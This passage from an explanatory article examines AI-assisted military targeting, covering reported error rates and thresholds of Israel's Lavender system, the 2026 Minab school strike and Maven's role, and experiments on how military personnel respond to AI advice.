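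Later reporting has supported the existence of the tools more than the numbers. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". The film *NAZA* has 24 anonymous witnesses, but according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), Abraham also wrote many of the earlier investigations, and much of what the film presents had already appeared. A critic fairly objected in The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* that the witnesses cover different subjects, so their number does not mean that 24 people corroborate each claim.

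Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military again denied letting AI select targets. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, the military also argues that many intelligence staff saw only the early planning of a strike, so they may have mistaken a provisional casualty figure for the one commanders eventually approved. The film-makers reply that some of their sources helped give final approval.

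### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

If the reported figures are accurate, approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One analyst could finish the list in 26 eight-hour shifts, and ten analysts could finish it in three days.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Eight-hour shifts for one analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s account) | 206 hours | 26 |
| 3 minutes (the Post's minimum) | 1,850 hours | 231 |
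| 10 minutes (illustrative) | 6,167 hours | 771 |
| 5 hours (the Post's maximum) | 185,000 hours | 23,125 |

If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, the list contains 3,700 people who don't belong on it. If reviewers catch a quarter of them, 2,775 remain, and if they catch half, 1,850 remain. These shares are assumptions, and a quarter is generous if reviewers check only that the target is male. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and that check would miss all of those mistakes.

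Spending ten minutes on each name would take thirty times as long, but a hundred analysts could still get through the list in about eight shifts. Suppose the extra time raised the share of errors caught from a quarter to half. The review would then take 925 more wrongly marked people off the list and require 5,961 more hours, or about six and a half hours for each of them. That seems a small amount of work to save a life, although an army at war might reply that it also needed its analysts elsewhere. The extra time also helps only if the reviewer has new evidence to look at. Ten minutes with the phone record that led the software to make the mistake may catch nothing, while a second human source might expose it at once.

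Every input can be disputed. The military denies that a kill list of this kind existed. B. said the number of people Lavender marked peaked at 37,000 and changed constantly with the threshold. Nobody claims that the air force attacked all of them.

The 10 per cent error rate comes from one internal check that no outsider has audited. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. A bigger problem is that the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so someone it counted as correctly identified could have been a clerk or police officer and not a fighter. The share of people whom the military could not lawfully target could therefore have been higher than 10 per cent.

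The 20-second figure is one man's estimate for one step, and an examination of expected civilian deaths still followed. B. also said he checked dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty names would have taken him 20 minutes, so this step is unlikely to have filled his shift. The short check seems to reflect a decision about what was worth checking more than a lack of time.

### The threshold

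Lowering the threshold adds people to the list who resemble known militants less than those already on it. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more targets. He said that when the military defined Hamas membership more broadly, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Rehak goes further, saying the military lowered the threshold whenever it had aircraft to spare, until it had enough targets. He and Woodcock rely largely on the same anonymous testimony, so their accounts aren't independent confirmation.

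An example with invented numbers can show how much the threshold matters. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly. A lower threshold marks 17,000 more, 30 per cent of them wrongly, because they resemble the known cases less closely.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 20,000 | 37,000 |
| Correctly marked | 18,000 | 29,900 |
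| Wrongly marked | 2,000 | 7,100 |
| Wrongly marked after reviewers catch half | 1,000 | 3,550 |

Even if reviewers catch half of all errors, the lower threshold leaves 3,550 people wrongly marked, compared with 2,000 under the strict threshold without any review. But the lower threshold also finds 11,900 more real members, so a commander has a military reason to choose it. The commander has to judge whether reaching those extra members, most of them junior, justifies the additional mistakes, because software can't make that judgment. The choice of threshold determines most of the outcome before analysts begin their review.

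The permitted number of civilian deaths probably matters even more than the error rate. Two sources told +972 Magazine that officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member, and B. said the limit dropped to five for a time and then rose again. In a thousand strikes, a 10 per cent error rate means a hundred misidentified targets, while a limit of 15 allows up to 15,000 civilian deaths and a limit of five up to 5,000. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of how many people died.

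The military accepts that it used numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm, but says a threshold determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* also describes a separate investigation, which found that an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October gave mid-ranking officers the authority to approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked up to 20 civilian lives.

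People below the top ranks also made important choices. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it had been a serious decision for someone at his level.

### What the officer and the pilot could check

According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. The officer reviewing a name could look for signs that the phone had passed to someone else, ask for a human source, or check whether the man was still active in the group. But unless somebody told him, he could not easily tell why the software had given a score of 83 rather than 60, or whether the threshold had dropped since the day before.

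At a 10 per cent error rate, an officer who approved 60 names a day would have approved about six wrong ones. Patriot operators rarely saw a false alarm, which helps explain why they weren't ready for one. Lavender's errors were common, but a reviewer who checked only for a male voice would never have learned which names were wrong. Automation bias may have contributed, but it is an incomplete explanation because, according to the sources, their superiors had told them to treat the output much like an order.

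Senior commanders' intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and a former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander would have needed this information to take more care with the names Lavender produced.

The order that reached a pilot or a gunner identified a building rather than a person. Like the launcher crew in the farmyard example, they could authenticate the order but had little means of checking the facts behind it. They might notice people on the roof or a vehicle that should not be there, but they could not tell whether the man inside was a fighter or had borrowed a fighter's phone. An order to bomb a house at night might well trouble them, but to judge whether it was lawful, they would need to know who the target was, what military advantage his death would bring and how many other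 people were asleep in the building. They depended on the officers who had approved the name for all of that information.

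## The Minab school strike of 2026: what each person could check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An American database still listed the school building as part of the military base next door, and nobody corrected the entry before the war began. This was an older and more ordinary kind of mistake than a wrong software-generated score, which officers in Gaza had to check for.

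The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts differ on how much AI had to do with the strike.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it once took "about eight or nine systems" to get from a detected target to a strike, and people moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Both remarks appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

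The Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 sources into its version by 2024, and the number has since grown. The system can combine drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and it shows where friendly forces and civilian populations are.

It makes recommendations at two points. Image-recognition programs search video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box round anything that resembles a target, for a person to confirm. After the user picks a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

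The yellow boxes probably had little to do with Minab. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed site such as a naval base usually comes from a list that analysts have built up over years. Maven can display such a site and help plan the attack on it, but the site's description comes from the database.

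Claude, Anthropic's language model, works inside Maven through another Palantir product. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising relevant documents. The smaller role fits better with a target list that Centcom had largely compiled before the war. No public account shows what, if anything, Claude produced about the school. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Claude after a dispute over permitted uses.

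The figure of 1,000 is better supported as a count of strikes. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. It also argues that the speed need not make targeting less rigorous. As evidence of efficiency, it cites army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. But this comparison doesn't measure how often either group would have noticed that a building had changed its use, and the people no longer needed may have included some who would have noticed.

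### The building changed and the record did not

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building in the same compound as the base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. By 2016, a fence separated the building from the base and the building had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

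The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* describes other signs in satellite images: the nearby watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened and a sports field covered part of the asphalt. The school's blue and pink walls were visible in satellite images by 2018, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), and anyone with a browser could have found its website or its entry in a local business listing. The school belonged to a network affiliated with the IRGC, which might have made its location seem less odd to an analyst but did not make it a military target.

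At least one American, an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets, noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the database the United States uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports this and adds that people reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst also told one other person.

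MIDB dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still makes MIDB the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists.

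This double role could weaken the safeguard of checking targets against the no-strike list. If nobody had recorded the school in the database behind both lists, that check would have found no conflict. This is an inference from the doctrine, because no published account describes the check for Minab.

Officials have blamed outdated imagery. According to The New York Times, targeting staff were using pictures that nobody had updated in seven years. If that figure is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the fence was at least three years old and the coloured walls were already visible. The staff therefore had the evidence, and the age of the imagery explains less than it seems to. Somebody needed to compare the pictures with earlier ones or question why a naval base had pink walls.

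Commanders may also have had a more general warning. Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed database notices warning that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

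This is compatible with Bloomberg's finding that the analyst's remark never reached commanders. They would have learned from the remark that the building was probably no longer military. The notices could show them only that the entry was old, but that is enough reason for a commander to ask for a new picture.

Updating every target entry would have taken too long. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. Rechecking only the riskiest entries would have been much quicker. If 300 of the first day's targets rested on pictures more than five years old, and two analysts each spent an hour on each target, the work would have taken 600 hours, or about two shifts for 40 analysts. These numbers are invented and assume that recent images were available, but the delay would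 probably have been days. If the need for surprise ruled out even that delay, the commander could have left the oldest entries off the first day's list.

### The morning of the strike

US officials said American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 am local time. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that school staff began contacting parents at around 10 am to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile arriving at about 11.16. A mother said the school rang her at 11.08 and the missile struck as her husband got there at 11.20. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm, collected the last two accounts and others that also point to the later time.

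The teacher said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved some pupils into the prayer room for safety after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided munitions that worked as intended. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long that included the school and at least six buildings on the base. Nothing else within five kilometres was hit between 28 February and 2 March. Planners had most likely given the school building its own aimpoint, as one of a set.

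Published death tolls vary a good deal.

| Who gives the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Not stated | 150 students |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported them | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

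The figure of 168 children is probably a misunderstanding. The Guardian quoted Iranian state media as reporting a total of 168 deaths, which the prosecutor revised to 156 after what he called detailed investigations. His count includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. He also listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, although early reports often called the site a girls' school.

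Airwars has the best-supported figure, because it identified all 157 people by name and looked for sources other than the prosecutor. An older minimum of 152 still appears further down its page. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also gave 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### How much AI had to do with it

In the first weeks, most officials blamed stale data alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, they told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to "human error in wartime". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also calls it a human error, not a machine error. Stale data was certainly a problem before Maven was in wide use. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10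 or 20 years old.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have exposed it. That depends on what the software examines. A program that compared pictures from 2013 and 2019 might well have spotted the fence, but one that summarised the database entry would have repeated the error in clear, confident prose. Albergotti also reports that reviewers could have requested a computer analysis of changes between satellite images of the site, but commonly did so only after noticing something odd. This practice usually left out the sites that nobody had thought to question, where the software could have helped most.

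Bloomberg published a fuller account in September 2026, citing officials involved in the inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Bloomberg's main claim about AI, which is that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

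Both statements can be true. Maven may have worked as its makers intended while its users believed it performed a check that it did not. This form of automation bias would be hard to see from outside, because there was no wrong output for anyone to accept. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a false alarm, Maven's users seem to have taken the lack of an alarm as reassurance. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. That suggests the earlier version either lacked this function or performed it badly.

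The stronger claims about AI's role are less well supported. The Arms Control Association writes that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended attacking the site. Bloomberg's own summary in October, carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, mentions flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, but no such recommendation. Even if Maven did recommend the site, it probably did so because of the database label.

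Some commentary also cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times repeated these figures after the strike. They come from a 2024 report, so they describe older software, and they measure object recognition in images. Nobody has shown that a misread image put the school on the list.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former Centcom commander, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the current commander, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. They are very probably right, since nothing published suggests that software ordered the attack, but a person also approved the shots at the Tornado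 and the Iranian airliner.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a target is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures that already exist. In Minab, this would most likely have happened through speed. Bloomberg's sources said that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, planners without Maven could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. They might have left out a small base in Minab or looked at it more carefully. They might also have chosen it because it was near the Strait of Hormuz, and made the same mistake.

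### From the database to the missile crew

The people who maintained the database had the best chance of correcting the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for MIDB, and according to The New York Times, the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school as a military target when Centcom received it. The agency's staff could not have stopped a strike, but they could have changed the label. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would then have taken the school off the target list. Staff presumably could also see when someone had last reviewed the entry, but they could not see the 2019 remark unless a colleague had copied it into the entry. The DIA has not directly addressed the mislabelled site, though a spokesperson said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources.

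The analyst who wrote the remark knew more about the building than anyone else in the chain is reported to have known, but had the least power over what happened to it. The analyst could describe the change and tell a colleague, and did both. The tool had no link to the target database, and it isn't clear whether its users knew this. If they didn't, an analyst could reasonably have believed that the correction was on its way to the database. Later reviewers of the building could have found the same signs, but they may never have seen the remark.

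The role of the Maven user at Centcom is harder to reconstruct because nobody has published what this user's screen showed. Judging from what the software can do, the user would have seen the site on a map with its military label, among hundreds of others. Maven combines many sources, so the user could probably have opened recent imagery of Minab, asked for the date of the intelligence or referred the site back to an analyst. It is unclear whether Maven displayed the age of an entry as prominently as its label. A user who expected the software to flag old intelligence would have had little reason to look for it by hand.

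Military lawyers review Centcom's target list, but they too depend on the description they receive, and an IRGC naval facility would have looked like a lawful target in wartime. The most useful question they could have asked was when anyone had last confirmed what the building was. It is not known whether a lawyer asked this about Minab. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires militaries to learn from the strike and reform.

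Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked the same question, but Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not examine the site before the strike, according to an account of Bloomberg's findings published by Iran's Mehr news agency.

The commander had the most power to stop the strike. American doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding to hit a target and requires them to distinguish military sites from civilian ones. A commander can also order the optional vetting, which covers any new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this vetting before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it remains unclear whether Centcom used the optional vetting. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former director, said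 a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

If CNN's sources are right, only senior commanders both saw the warnings about old intelligence and had the authority to act on them. In their defence, nobody can personally examine a thousand targets, and the order for an overwhelming assault came from above them. The reports do not name these commanders or establish whether any of them read a warning about Minab.

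Everything here about what the missile crew saw is inference. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which crews usually launch from ships or submarines far from the target. Like the launcher crew in the farmyard example, they could authenticate the order but not check the facts behind it. Any target name taken from the database would have described a military facility. The second missile was less than a minute behind the first, so news of the first explosion could not have helped.

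A sailor could in theory have asked how old the intelligence was. But the same question applied to every fixed target fired on that day, and the crew had no sign that this one was different.

### The fight over the inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported in March that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that satellite imagery showing fragments of an American missile could be "AI generated".

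Cooper ordered an inquiry and had an Air Force general from outside Centcom lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

The military also left out a review that normally follows a notable strike. Analysts assess bomb damage in three stages. Within a week, they finished the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target. In the third, the DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered this stage, according to Cohen's sources. The US official replied that the outside inquiry was meant to replace it and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike, which is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its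 own data.

It is a poor reason for also restricting access to the interviews with service members involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said Centcom had "locked down" these interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them. American forces were still attacking Iran at the time, and staff choosing new targets from the same database could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

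In its published report, the UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a separate strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. According to Hindustan Times, the 18-page report is not binding, but courts could eventually use it as evidence.

In Congress, pressure for the Pentagon's own findings has come mainly from Democrats. More than 70 of them wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 8 October asking about civilian casualties in Iran. A Republican, Representative Thomas Massie, has also cited the school in articles of impeachment against Hegseth, according to Mehr.

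Hegseth's advisers have told some Pentagon staff that they intend to hold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that it was still going on. The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

The House and Senate have both drafted language for the annual defence policy bill to force the release of the investigation report, and negotiators were still working on a final version in mid-October. The House provision, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee, which could receive it without the public seeing it. Because the 30 days start only when the report is complete, the Pentagon could put off the deadline for as long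 as it describes the investigation as ongoing.

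## Tests of whether military personnel catch an AI's mistakes

Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. An inquiry into a disaster can uncover such reliance, but it can't show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and decide when the machine gets one wrong, so they can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss.

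Few experiments have tested whether military personnel catch an AI's mistakes, and their results seem to contradict earlier work with civilians. Military participants have mostly ignored or distrusted AI advice, while civilians in a 2024 study often followed random advice about whom to kill. The results probably differ partly because of how much the participants could see for themselves.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

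In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries whom two of the researchers had surveyed in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

The participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

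After most answers, a fictional teammate offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and they moved on without advice.

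The researchers based their main comparison on only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures suggest that automation bias was rare and algorithm aversion very common, but both rates are easy to misread.

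### What the percentages count

The 3.9 per cent is 20 trials out of 516, and the 9.0 per cent is 143 out of 1,592. These totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 such trials, which is close to the published total. Participants could follow wrong advice only in trials where they received it, so if about half the advice was wrong, the error rates in those trials would be roughly double.

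| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times they followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 258 | 796 |
| Share of wrong-advice trials | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The researchers' model, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row shows how often people follow an AI that is wrong, which is a more useful measure. The figures come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice, which adjusts for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice scores. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, but they don't overlap.

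The figure for rejecting correct advice has a bigger problem, because it almost certainly includes participants who were right to begin with. The researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch after correct advice. Cadets kept their answer in 229 of roughly 258 such trials. They had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice trials. If they did as well in the test, about 199 of their 258 answers already agreed with the advice, and they rejected it in about 30 of the remaining 59 or so trials.

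Civilians had scored 52 per cent in practice, so the same calculation gives about 304 refusals in 382 disagreements, or 80 per cent, compared with about half for the cadets. Participants had no time limit in practice, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the two groups may have differed in how well they used good advice, despite their matching 45 per cent figures. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

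The cadets also paid attention to how the instructions described the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Civilians barely responded to either description. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, though cadets switched much less than civilians in both.)

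The researchers see this as evidence of calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches a system's reliability. It is sensible to rely more on a well-tested tool outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the advice was just as likely to be wrong when it came from the "extensively tested" adviser. The cadets had no reason to suspect this, so their behaviour was reasonable, but that behaviour also means that a false claim about testing would influence them more than it would influence civilians.

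### Did training make the difference?

The West Point experiment can't establish that training works, because the researchers didn't test the cadets before and after a course on AI or compare them with cadets who had not taken one. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as proof that it does. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One more cautiously that the study "suggests" such training could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

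The three years between the two surveys are a serious weakness. The researchers reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. But people's willingness to follow an AI's advice also depends on their experience of AI, and by 2025 many had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been more sceptical, or might have become used to asking software for answers. Without a new civilian sample, nobody can say how much of the gap would remain.

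The cadets were also much better at the task. With only two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little reason to stand by an answer when somebody disagrees. A gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the explanation. But a score from five attempts is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

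Another result from the same model weakens the case that lessons about AI protected the cadets. The researchers scored each participant on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Cadets scored higher on all three, but a participant's combined score did not predict who followed wrong advice. If the lessons had helped, one would expect people who knew more about AI to make fewer of these mistakes. The cadets may have done better because of some other part of their military education, the kind of student West Point admits, or how seriously they took the exercise. The 236 participants were also volunteers from a group of 529.

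### Mistakes the software never mentions

The West Point experiment measured only how people respond to advice they receive. People can also fail to act because the software gave no alert, which researchers call an error of omission. The rounds without advice could not detect such errors because participants had no chance to revise their answers. Maven's users seem to have made this kind of error before the Minab strike.

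A US Navy experiment came closer to measuring whether personnel catch an AI's mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. A software aid drew a dashed circle round possible targets, but it sometimes circled harmless objects and sometimes missed real targets. When the aid missed a target, the researchers counted a miss if the operator also failed to report it. They defined misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that an operator accepted, and disuse as the share of its correct cues that an operator rejected. These denominators, unlike West Point's, show directly how people responded to each kind of cue.

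The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched in four sessions, three of them with the aid. As they grew tired, their accuracy with the aid held steady, but they trusted it less. Their ratings of their own confidence also predicted less reliably whether they were right. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

It isn't clear that the aid kept their accuracy up, because no one searched without it while tired. The navy also keeps the aid's real error rates secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the operators trusted it too much or too little.

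### When participants could not look again

The strongest evidence of people following bad advice comes from civilians who had to rely on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran simulated drone missions with 135 American undergraduates and then with 423 American adults online. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

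In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies, and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

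The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes. It wasn't analysing the pictures, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of the right answer. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online group's from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

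The students were right about 72 per cent of the time on their own, so a robot that disagreed with them was wrong about 72 per cent of the time, and they would have done better to ignore it. They received no feedback during the task, so they could not find this out. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs, with average confidence of 49 out of 100 compared with 66.

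Making the robot more like a person changed little. Online participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. This problem can therefore arise with a military screen that has no face or voice.

These percentages count only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the 3.9 per cent at West Point. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedure and that others should repeat the work with trained people. The later experiments with military participants have partly done so, but none copied the most important feature of this one. The West Point rounds most like this test were the harder ones in which participants could not verify the advice, and the researchers left those out of their main comparison.

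The opposite happened in an Australian experiment, where participants had a clear view of the person they might shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played a gunner with a remote weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong.

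The labels, even wrong ones, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, and they think this warning may have led some to ignore them. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on what they see for themselves.

In one set of clips, the trainees were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, they decided correctly about 29 per cent of the time with the camera and 93 per cent with the rifle. A wrong decision about the camera meant shooting a man who posed no threat. A correct label could have told the trainees what he was holding, but there is no sign that it helped.

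With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But its results fit the suspicion, raised by the Patriot and Vincennes cases, that a warning alone can make people less willing to rely on software even when it is right. Gunners also need to know when the software tends to be wrong.

### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real targeting tool

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July, is the largest experimental study with military participants and the closest to real targeting. Schneier (2026) drew attention to it in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would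 cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists the three as leaders of a project with the same design. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

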